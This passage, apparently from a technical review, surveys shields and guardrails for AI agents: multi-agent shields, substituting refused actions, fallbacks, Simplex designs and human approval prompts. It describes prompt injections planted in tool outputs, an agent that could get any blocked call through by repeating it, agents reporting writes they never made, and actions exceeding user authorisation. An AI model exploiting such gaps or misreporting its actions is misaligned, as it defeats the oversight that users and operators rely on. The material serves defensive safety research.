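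If all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield becomes a central one. Xiao and colleagues keep the computation manageable by looking only k steps ahead, but Brorholt and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee safety beyond those k steps. The braking vehicle had the same problem when its shield looked too few steps ahead. Xiao and colleagues also let the system learn its model of the environment, in which case they claim safety only with high probability.

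A different approach starts with a central shield and splits it among the agents. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, a 2022 method by Melcer and colleagues begins with one safe joint action in each situation, then adds actions to each agent's permitted set as long as every combination of permitted actions remains safe. The agents no longer need to communicate, but someone has to compute the central shield first.

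| Design | What one shield covers | Communication at run time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All agents | Between all agents and the shield | Cost grows exponentially with the number of agents |
| Factored | One region | Within regions and at borders | Crowded regions and delays at borders |
| Dynamic | Agents close together | Within each group | Limited lookahead, and one large shield if all agents gather |
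| Split central shield | One agent | None | Requires a central shield first |
| Ordered guarantees | One agent | None | Requires suitable guarantees and an order |
| Circular contract | One agent | None, if each agent can work out its own permissions | Requires a computation on the joint state |

### What designers still do by hand

Brorholt and colleagues supply the guarantees themselves and call finding them "an art". A guarantee has to be strong enough for the agents that rely on it and weak enough for its own agent to keep. In the plant, the guarantee that no tank ever runs empty met both conditions. Requiring each unit to keep its tank at least half full would make the units downstream safer, but a unit might have no shield that could ensure this.

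Designers also choose the order and decide what each agent observes. Adding a variable may make a local shield possible or let it permit more actions, but it makes the local game larger. For factored shields, designers also have to define the regions, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand for each problem.

Adalat and colleagues automate part of the search for contracts. A program lists combinations of short promises and tests each one. For their platoon, it tested 12,001 and certified 22, only one of which was stricter than the global requirement. During training, another program tries the certified contracts and uses most often those that earn the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout each episode.

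The program builds its promises from facts that the researchers defined for each environment, such as whether a robot is giving way in a queue. It can find a useful combination of these facts, but it can't discover that giving way matters. In one environment, where agents hold doors open for a runner by standing on pressure plates, the program considered only two combinations and certified one.

### When an agent has no shield

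If the computation finds no local shield for one agent, the designer can look for another promise to rely on, let the agent observe more or weaken the requirement. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example in which two agents move on a grid and can't see anything. Their observations never change, so no shield that uses only the current observation can keep them from colliding while letting them reach their targets. Yang and Yoshida instead fix a safe sequence of joint positions in advance. Each local shield tracks the current step in that sequence and permits the move for that step.

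A local shield can also be left with no safe action during a run. Yang and Yoshida measured how often this happened on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, where agents chose at random among the permitted moves. They varied how many cells away an agent could see (its observation radius).

| Agents | Observation radius | Shield had no safe action | All agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
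| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |

No shielded agents collided, whereas 72.7 per cent of runs with two unshielded agents ended in a collision. A more cautious shield never ran out of actions, but it often kept the agents from moving, and two agents reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs.

An agent may also join the group without a shield, for example when an operator replaces one car in the platoon. With ordered guarantees, the agents before it are unaffected, because their shields never relied on it. If car 5 has no shield, cars 1 to 4 still keep their distance from the car ahead, provided that car 5 moves only in ways the model allows. Cars 6 to 9 lose their guarantee, because car 5 can now hit car 6, which may then be unable to provide the guarantee that car 7 relies on. Car 6 cannot use a local shield that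 makes no assumption about car 5, because no such shield exists. On the ring road, one unshielded car removes the guarantee for every car, because each relies on the one behind it.

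## Replacing a refused action

A shield's guarantee concerns the actions it refuses. After a refusal, the agent still has to finish its task, so something must replace the action it proposed. Sometimes the agent finds a replacement itself, as Baheri and Wei's 3B model did when it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The shield can also choose a certified substitute.

### Generate, discard, rank

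*VACS*, by Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, does this for panels of language models that reason about a problem together. The software turns each piece of an agent's written reasoning into a structured step, made up of an operation, its arguments and a claim. The shield then handles each step as follows:

1. It checks the proposed step a against the agent's constraints and executes it unchanged if it passes.
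2. If a fails, it generates a finite list of candidates, using rules, a search or a model.
3. It discards every candidate that fails the same check.
4. It gives each remaining candidate a′ the score λ₁ × Sim(a′, a) + λ₂ × Fact(a′, s) and executes the one with the highest score. Sim measures similarity to the refused step, Fact measures factual support in the current state s, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.
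5. If no candidate remains, it abstains.

Suppose the file-editing agent has confirmation to change file A but proposes writing a new price list to file B. The shield refuses, because no change to a production file may happen without confirmation for that file. It generates four candidates, with invented scores and weights of 0.5 each:

| Candidate | Check | Similarity | Factual support | Score |
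|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the price list to file A | Pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Read the change request for file B | Pass | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Write a shorter price list to file B | Fail | – | – | – |
| Delete file B | Fail | – | – | – |

The shield writes the price list to file A, which destroys the file's contents. The rule permits this because file A has a confirmation, even though that confirmation was for a different change. Reading the change request would have been the sensible choice, but with these scores the shield would choose it only if factual support counted more than twice as much as similarity. If the generator had produced only the last two candidates, the shield would have abstained and left file A intact.

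### What the guarantee covers

*VACS* guarantees that every step the shield executes satisfies the constraints encoded for that agent, because the shield executes only steps that pass the check and abstains otherwise. The candidates may not include a correct step, a limit that Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge.

A missing rule does more damage when a shield substitutes actions than when it only blocks them. If the shield only blocks, a gap in the specification matters only when the agent proposes an action that the missing rule would have forbidden. A shield that substitutes can also select such an action itself, because it chooses replacements from whatever the rules allow. In the example, the agent never proposed touching file A.

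Mistakes by the verifier matter more too, because each extra candidate gives it another chance to make one. If a verifier misses 10 per cent of unsafe steps independently, and the generator offers ten unsafe candidates, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The constraints in *VACS* are formal rules in a language modelled on Lean, but the software first has to extract the structured step from free text. If it extracts the wrong claim, the verifier checks something the agent did not write.

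### Three obligations for a panel

For several agents, *VACS* uses assume-guarantee reasoning. Agent j's assumption Aⱼ is that the messages it receives have an agreed, checked form. Its guarantee Gⱼ is that each step it executes satisfies its constraints and preserves a local invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout. The designers then have to prove three things:

- **O1:** Aⱼ implies Gⱼ for every agent j, so each shield works if the messages are in order.
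- **O2:** G₁, …, Gₙ together imply A₁, …, Aₙ, so agents that keep their guarantees send messages that the others can rely on.
- **O3:** G₁, …, Gₙ together imply the global invariant, here that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

O1 and O2 make the agents' promises circular, like those of the cars on the ring road. The same induction over time works if the rounds are synchronised and agents act only on messages from earlier rounds. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad exclude asynchronous updates from the guarantee.

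O3 is harder to satisfy than it looks. One constraint in *VACS* forbids steps that contradict an established fact. Suppose two agents are investigating a break-in, and in the same round one claims that a server is clean and the other claims that it is compromised. Neither claim contradicts an established fact, so both agents satisfy the constraint, but the panel now contradicts itself. The rounds therefore also need a fixed tie-breaking rule, which can put one claim first and have the shield check the other against it. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad require tie-breaking of this kind. They name a method for discharging each obligation but do not work through a proof for the panels they tested.

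### The VACS benchmarks

The shield is one of four layers. Another layer learns how much weight each agent gives to completeness, conciseness, generality, soundness and safety, from human comparisons and the agent's past reasoning. A third settles disagreements by a weighted vote, and the last explains the result. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested panels of four agents on 200 mathematics problems, more than 1,200 medical questions and 500 cybersecurity incidents. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the percentage of logically inconsistent results.

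| Method | Cybersecurity | Medicine | Mathematics | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.0 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 31.7 |
| Weighted vote | 68.0 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 28.4 |
| Informed voting | 72.0 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 25.0 |
| Shield only | 82.0 | 78.5 | 94.0 | 7.8 |
| VACS | 90.0 | 85.4 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

The text of *VACS* gives the gains over the shield-only baseline as 1.0 points in mathematics, 6.9 in medicine and 3.0 in cybersecurity. The first two match the table, but the table gives 8.0 for cybersecurity. The text also calls the shield-only method the strongest baseline, but informed voting did better in medicine, and the gain over it is 3.6 points.

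To find out what each layer contributes, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad removed them one at a time on the mathematics problems:

| Version | Correct (%) | Inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal values for all agents | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| No shields | 95.0 | 14.7 |
| Majority vote in place of the weighted vote | 90.5 | 2.0 |
| No explanations | 95.0 | 0.0 |

With a majority vote, the share of correct answers was 90.5 per cent both with the shields and in the baseline without them. On this benchmark, replacing refused steps made the panel's reasoning more consistent but its answers no more accurate. The drop in inconsistency is also close to what the design ensures, since the shields forbid contradictions. There is no comparison with an unshielded baseline for the cybersecurity incidents, where a bad substitute would matter more.

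Zhang, Goel and Ahmad gave the four agents artificial values by instructing them to favour rigour, efficiency, safety or a balance, and the first layer then recovered those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly circular and call the whole system a proof of concept.

*VACS* gives no abstention rate. In adversarial stress tests, the system "rejects or remaps" unsafe actions 96.8 per cent of the time, but this figure combines abstentions with substitutions. A shield that always abstained would score 100 per cent. The results don't show how often the search found a substitute, or how often that substitute was any good. In the other 3.2 per cent of cases, an unsafe action got through. If the guarantee held in those cases, the action must have been unsafe in a way that the encoded constraints did not cover.

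### A threshold that removes rules

One reason for such gaps may be the way *VACS* selects constraints. Each agent's five value weights add up to 1, and its shield enforces only the constraints whose weight exceeds a threshold θ. Take an agent with these weights:

| Value | Weight | Enforced at θ = 0.1 | Enforced at θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.20 | Yes | No |
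| Generality | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Soundness | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| Safety | 0.08 | No | No |

The safety constraint forbids actions that violate hard limits in the task description. This agent's shield ignores the constraint because the agent gives safety little weight, so a step that breaks a hard limit passes. The shield's guarantee still holds, because nobody encoded the limit for this agent. The final vote may catch the problem if another agent on the panel gives safety enough weight, but the vote checks only the panel's answer, not the steps that led to it. Enforcing the safety constraint for every agent and using the weights only to rank candidates would be safer.

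By the printed formula, raising θ can only remove constraints, so a higher threshold should permit more actions. At 0.5, at most one constraint can survive, because two weights above 0.5 would add up to more than 1. *VACS* nevertheless describes a higher threshold as a stricter shield. It also reports that inconsistency disappears once θ reaches 0.2.

The test with equal values for all agents doesn't fit the formula well either. Each weight is then 0.2, so any threshold of 0.2 or more, including the 0.4 that Zhang, Goel and Ahmad call optimal, removes all five constraints. Yet they report no inconsistencies for the version with equal values. Either the program selects constraints differently from the formula, or this test used a lower threshold.

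The accuracy figures don't agree either. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was 82.0 per cent at the supposedly optimal threshold and 56.0 per cent at θ = 0.5, compared with 95.0 per cent in the main table. In a second test, which varied how much the vote favours accurate agents, accuracy peaked at 88.0 per cent. *VACS* doesn't explain why the main result is so much higher than any of these.

### The nearest safe action

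In control engineering, a shield often searches for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this action projection and write it as

ã = the action â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

where φ(s, â) is 1 if the verifier certifies â in state s. If a robot proposes a speed of 2 metres per second and the verifier certifies speeds up to 1.4, the shield executes 1.4. The robot still moves in the direction it wanted, only more slowly.

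Projection is less helpful when the safe actions form separate groups. Suppose an obstacle ahead rules out all steering angles between 10° left and 10° right. If an agent proposes steering 2° right, projection changes it to 10° right, even if the agent's destination is on the left.

For tool calls, it's often unclear what "close" means. Krasowski and colleagues point out that discrete actions may have no suitable distance. One can measure how similar the text of two calls is, but the two writes in the earlier example differ only in the file name, and that difference causes the damage. The formula for the shield in *VACS* is a projection, but the paper's text and pseudocode describe the ranked search.

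Projection, which picks the safe action closest to the refused one, gave no advantage in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. They compared it with masking, a form of pre-shielding, and with simple replacement, which takes a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. The tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and simple replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Both tasks consist of keeping a system stable, so a failsafe action also tends to serve the task. A software agent's failsafe action is usually to stop, which rarely serves its task.

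### Returning the verdict to the model

A language model can often propose its own substitute, with the advantage that the task is already in its context. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does this while generating each tool call. It uses a solver to check the call before it runs. If the call would violate the specification, Agent-C discards it and samples again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. After a fixed number of failures, it issues an error call that does nothing. The paper proves that every call Agent-C returns complies with the specification.

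Agent-C needs access to the model's token probabilities to resample a refused action. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again after each failure. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both methods kept to the policy in every run. Resampling completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks and 39.3 per cent of airline tasks, compared with 36.5 and 36.7 per cent for prompting again. On the retail tasks, resampling wasted about 18 tokens per invocation, compared with 257 for prompting again.

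Other systems explain the problem to the agent in words. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a 9-billion-parameter guard model to give one of three verdicts on each planned action: proceed, update or refuse. "Update" is for a legitimate task that an attacker has contaminated. The guard tells the agent which part to drop, the agent revises its plan, and the guard checks the new version, up to three times. In *ToolSafe* (2026), the agent gets little more than a general hint to try something safer.

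Sun and colleagues tested several guards on ASB, with malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. These are the results for one agent, Qwen3-32B:

| Guard | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ToolSafe | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| Three-verdict loop with ToolSafe's guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Three-verdict loop with an untrained guard | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
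| Three-verdict loop with the trained guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

The loop helped the user only when paired with a guard trained to separate the legitimate part of a task from the attack, and that guard let slightly more attacks through. Task completion improved less for a stronger agent. GPT-5.1 completed 70.4 per cent of the tasks with no guard and 72.8 per cent with the trained one, although the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.4 to 11.4 per cent.

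Sun and colleagues reported that most requests for an update needed only one more round. Of 1,885 requests, 93.4 per cent led to "proceed" or "refuse" after the first revision, and 2.5 per cent reached the limit of three. Agents could respond to a refusal with another unsafe call, but *RAIL Guard* (2026) recorded no case of this in 31 revisions. With so few revisions, the true rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

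Unlike Agent-C's solver, the guard in this loop is a language model and offers no guarantee. A formal verifier can also return its verdict in words, and its guarantee holds as long as it checks every revised call. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking an agent's calls against temporal rules, has a warning mode that breaks this condition. It blocks the first attempt but treats an immediate, identical repeat as a deliberate override and executes it. An agent can therefore get any call through in this mode by repeating it. The framework's stricter modes keep blocking the call or end the run.

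### Learning to recover

An agent driving a car has no time for a discussion and may have no safe way to stop. Pandya, Bland and colleagues presented ReGuard, a guardrail that takes over in such cases, in *From Refusal to Recovery* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). ReGuard adapts the safety filter of control theory, which combines a monitor with a fallback controller.

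Both parts come from one function, Q(z, a), where z is the guardrail's representation of the situation, built from text. Q is the closest the system will come to failure if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. If Q is positive, the guardrail allows the agent's action. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest Q.

For the vehicle approaching a wall, Q can be the smallest gap that will remain. At a gap of 3 and a speed of 2, Q is 2 for braking and 0 for keeping speed, so the filter makes the vehicle brake, as the exact shield does.

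Pandya and colleagues train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator, rather than computing Q from a model. In their main test, the guardrail reads a description of a road with obstacles and steers left, right or straight ahead. When it chose every action itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with access to the exact state reached the goal safely in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5 reached the goal in 39.5 per cent of runs, but it used minimal reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

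ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover when driving. It identified only 56 per cent of the actions from which its recovery would have failed. It relies on a learned estimate of Q, which has no certificate.

The most useful comparison in *From Refusal to Recovery* is with a guardrail that simply stops. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate of all because it ended the simulation before the crash, which no real car can do. It didn't help the agents reach the goal more often, and adding a separately trained recovery controller barely improved that rate, although one such controller drove almost as well as the exact version when it controlled the car throughout. The monitor had learned to detect only actions that cause a crash at the next step, so it handed over control when recovery was no longer possible. A substitute action has to come while recovery is still possible, so whoever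 designs the monitor has to know what the fallback can do.

In another test, a language model played a human driver and the guardrail gave it advice in sentences. The rate of crashes and other failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who followed only urgent-sounding advice. Pandya and colleagues supplied the guardrail with the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it persuaded the simulated driver rather than its ability to choose the right manoeuvre.

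### Safe substitutes that defeat the task

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a shopping site, where it could remove up to five items from a full cart before checkout. A run succeeded if the total came to less than $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of eight carts, and the unmodified 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on five. But the test didn't record what the customer wanted. In the example they show, ReGuard removed five items and left two, which cost $40.94 together. That would count as a success even if the customer had come for one of the removed items.

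A specification usually defines what must not happen, so many useless actions satisfy it. Some use up something the task needs. If each confirmation covers only one write, putting the price list in file A also uses up the permission for the change that file A was supposed to get. Others only waste time. A shield that replaces every refused write with another read of the change request is safe, but the file-editing agent runs out of its ten calls. The agent also may not notice that its action was replaced. If its transcript shows the write it proposed and not the one the shield executed, it will report that file B is up to date.

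Poor feedback can have the same effect when the agent makes its own substitutions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an experiment that inverted the feedback agents received. Gemini-3.7-Flash then followed the safety rules 100 per cent of the time and completed 4.7 per cent of its tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash followed the rules 87.4 per cent of the time and completed 19.8 per cent of its tasks.

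To avoid this, a shield can also require that each replacement leave the agent able to reach the goal through permitted actions. For the file-editing agent, that would rule out the write to file A and keep the read. The shield then needs a formal description of the goal as well as of the prohibitions, and nobody writes one for an everyday request. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found that only one enforcement system, Agent-C, substituted a compliant call, and that none produced a new section of a plan that was safe and still led to the goal. They suggest using plan repair, which changes a failed plan as little as possible, but the software would have to translate the agent's plan into formal terms and the repaired plan back into language.

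*Soteria* (2026) partly achieves this. A language model writes a plan with alternative branches, and a verifier checks the whole plan against the policy before the agent calls any tool. If a monitor later blocks a call, the agent gets guidance from the verified plan on how to continue. In its evaluation, no run violated the specification, and task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. However, the plan relies on a description of the tools, and if a call doesn't have the effect described, the verified route may no longer work.

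## Stopping, asking and falling back

If no replacement passes the check either, the system has to abstain. It can do this in several ways, each of which is safe only under certain conditions.

| Response | When it is safe |
|---|---|
| End the task | The situation does no harm if it stays as it is |
| Wait | The situation does no harm in the meantime, and something will end the wait |
| Gather information | The verifier has certified the lookup itself |
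| Ask a person | The system can wait safely for an answer, and the person can judge the action |
| Undo earlier steps | The verifier has certified the undoing, and nobody has relied on those steps |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | The fallback can keep the system safe from the current state |

Gathering more information is often the least disruptive option. If the file-editing agent lacks a confirmation, it can reread the change request, and what it finds may let the verifier certify the write. But some lookups have side effects. Opening a link can use up a one-time token, and a query to an outside search engine can reveal confidential text.

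### When stopping is always safe

Baheri and Wei's assumption that HALT is always available and harmless makes synthesis almost trivial. HALT never leads outside F, the set of states that don't violate the specification, so the deletion algorithm deletes nothing and the winning set is the whole of F. None of these states is a trap, so the shield only has to check the next state:

D(s) = {a : Post(s, a) ⊆ F}

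The shield can let the agent come within one step of harm, because the agent can still halt there.

A one-step check rules out harm with certainty, but it can't keep the accumulated probability of harm within a set limit because it evaluates each risky call without counting earlier ones. To enforce such a limit, the shield has to plan for the whole task or track the risk already taken.

### When stopping does harm

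An agent that edits files can usually stop between two calls because the files stay as they are. A vehicle approaching a wall keeps moving, so its shield has to intervene while there is still room to brake.

A half-finished payment can be a trap too. Suppose an agent pays a supplier in two calls. The first moves the money into a holding account, and the second releases it to the supplier. The specification forbids leaving money in the holding account overnight. If the verifier refuses the second call, perhaps because the supplier's bank details have changed, the agent can't just halt, and needs another call that returns the money.

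If the bank guarantees that returns succeed, the shield can permit the first call. If the release and the return could both fail every time, the deletion algorithm removes the state in between, and the shield refuses the first call. The problem disappears if the bank offers both steps as one indivisible transaction, because the agent then cannot stop halfway.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long worked with equipment that can't just stop. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager rejected a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The paper's Simplex architecture lets engineers install new software in a running plant even though that software may contain errors.

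A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a baseline controller that performs less well but is known to be safe. A decision module chooses which controller's command to execute. In shielding terms, these three parts are the agent, the fallback and the verifier.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change its contents. If the fast program takes too long or returns a list that isn't in order, the slow one sorts the list instead.

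A list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a controller's command is right. The decision module therefore checks only whether the system would stay within the range that the baseline controller can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The more complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the secondary one can fly it stably.

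*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this range as a set R of recoverable states. All of them are safe, and the baseline controller never leaves R if it starts there. The decision module can then execute an action a in state s if

Post(s, a) ⊆ R

This is the condition for a synthesised shield, with R in place of the winning set W. R can't be larger than W, because W contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. A Simplex system may therefore refuse actions that the most permissive shield would allow. In return, engineers only have to analyse one fallback, not every possible strategy.

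Some designs check the current state instead and add a margin, based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. If a drone can move at most 5 metres per second and the module decides every 0.2 seconds, a margin of 1 metre is enough for its position.

The fallback can take control temporarily. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module hands control back once the system is safe and stable.

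### Checking the fallback by simulation

R can be hard to calculate in advance, especially if the surroundings change. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, instead uses simulation to check whether a state is recoverable while the robot is running. At each time step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one step.
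2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the fallback reaches a state where it can stay safe for ever, such as standing still, and passes through no unsafe state on the way, the shield executes the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action for this step and starts again at the next one.

The proof that this keeps the robot safe is by induction over time. The robot starts at a safe resting point, which is recoverable. Suppose its current state is recoverable. If the agent's action leads to another recoverable state, the shield executes it. If not, the shield executes the fallback's action. The fallback could reach a resting point safely from the current state, so it can do so from the next state in one fewer step. If the robot is already at a resting point, it stays there. In every case, the next state is recoverable, and every recoverable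 state is safe.

The proof holds however the agent chooses its actions. The shield also avoids the trap that a limited lookahead can miss, because it accepts a simulated plan only if the plan ends somewhere the robot can stay. If N is too small, the shield refuses safe actions but doesn't admit unsafe ones.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The unshielded policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained for, and got further than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded cart stayed safe throughout. A third version had a fallback that could balance the pole near a resting point but could not return to one from further away. This version was also safe but hardly moved.

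Better fallbacks therefore let the agent do more. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method, and *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the change as searching for the way back to safety that earns the most reward.

### When the model is wrong

The simulation depends on an accurate model. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the shield will classify some states as recoverable even though the car can't stop from them. Bastani assumes that the robot's dynamics are known and deterministic and that its sensors locate obstacles accurately. Even the cart experiment doesn't fully meet the proof's conditions, because Bastani approximated the cart's equations to find the region where the fallback can balance the pole. Bastani acknowledges that the theoretical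 guarantee doesn't cover such approximations.

Later versions allow for uncertainty. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data, using a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The shield uses this estimate to decide whether to switch to the fallback.

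*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. The decision module always stores a complete plan that it has already checked. When the agent proposes a command, the fallback suggests a plan that begins with that command. If the new plan passes the check, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan. Each plan must end in a command that the system can safely repeat for ever.

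In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with the stored plans, all 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee holds only if there is a safe plan at the start and the model used for the checks is accurate.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the fallback and the decision module both run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can break the guarantee. If the system enters a state that its model had ruled out, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk, although even these may be too dangerous by then.

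### Undoing earlier steps

A software agent can sometimes leave an unsafe state by undoing its earlier actions. Suppose the file-editing agent has used chmod to loosen permissions on the production directory, and the verifier then refuses the write. Halting would leave the directory open. Restoring the old permissions is better, but the agent can only do this if it recorded them first.

It can also be reasonable to check an action less strictly if it can be undone. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language-model classifier decides whether to block risky actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the user's project skip this classifier because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

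Undoing an action can itself do damage. For example, the command "git reset --hard" returns files to an earlier version but discards any changes the user has not saved to the version history. The classifier therefore receives the repository's current status before it evaluates such a command.

Other steps have effects outside the system. The agent can't take back an email that someone has already read. It can request a refund, but the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the bank may keep its fee. A shield that relies on a refund as its escape route has to treat these consequences as possible outcomes.

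### Asking a person

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the pilot didn't respond to the cockpit warnings or to three radio calls from an instructor. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, software was the fallback for an unverified human controller. A system that asks a person for help also needs a safe fallback in case nobody answers.

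The file-editing agent's fallback can be to do nothing. Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm could fly in circles that don't cross while people decide what to do. Fuel limits how long the aircraft can circle, so the system also needs a deadline and a plan for when it passes.

A person's answer can affect the guarantee in two ways. If the specification forbids production writes without confirmation, the person's confirmation meets that condition, and the verifier can certify the write. If the person overrides a refusal instead, the action runs without a certificate. In either case, the verifier should check the action again when the answer arrives, because the file may have changed since the first check.

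The request also has to show what the person is approving. A question such as "May I finish the update?" leaves out the file, the change and whether anyone can reverse it. If the agent writes the explanation, it can make a harmful action look harmless. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier reads. A person could likewise see the exact command first, with facts that the verifier looked up itself.

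Even a clear answer from a user may authorise less than it seems to. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily authorised the agent to overwrite the version history.

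### Habitual approval

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts (an earlier figure was 93 per cent). By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

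These figures alone don't show that people are careless. Most commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But according to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. The research vendor running it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

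Letting the testers block commands too would have added little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the share blocked would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people working with their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline during a session was measured by comparing different people. The results are still a good reason not to count a routine prompt as a strong safety check. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

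Asking less often should help if the system saves its questions for unusual or irreversible actions. In auto mode, when an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, it ends the run instead.

People who get fewer questions may also take longer to answer them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them only when needed. An agent used this way must be able to wait safely for an answer.

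### Forcing an agent to stop

An attacker who can make a shield refuse actions may be able to stop the agent's work. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, planted instructions did not lower the 7B model's success rate, because the software let the model continue after each blocked delete. If the first refusal had ended the episode, the attacker could have stopped the task every time without getting any harmful action past the shield.

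A limit on repeated refusals makes this harder but not impossible. An attacker who can provoke three blocked calls in a row can end a Claude Code run that has no user interface. If a user is present, the decision passes to them, and the testers were much worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands. Users may look more closely if they learn that the software has just blocked three calls, but the experiment didn't test this.

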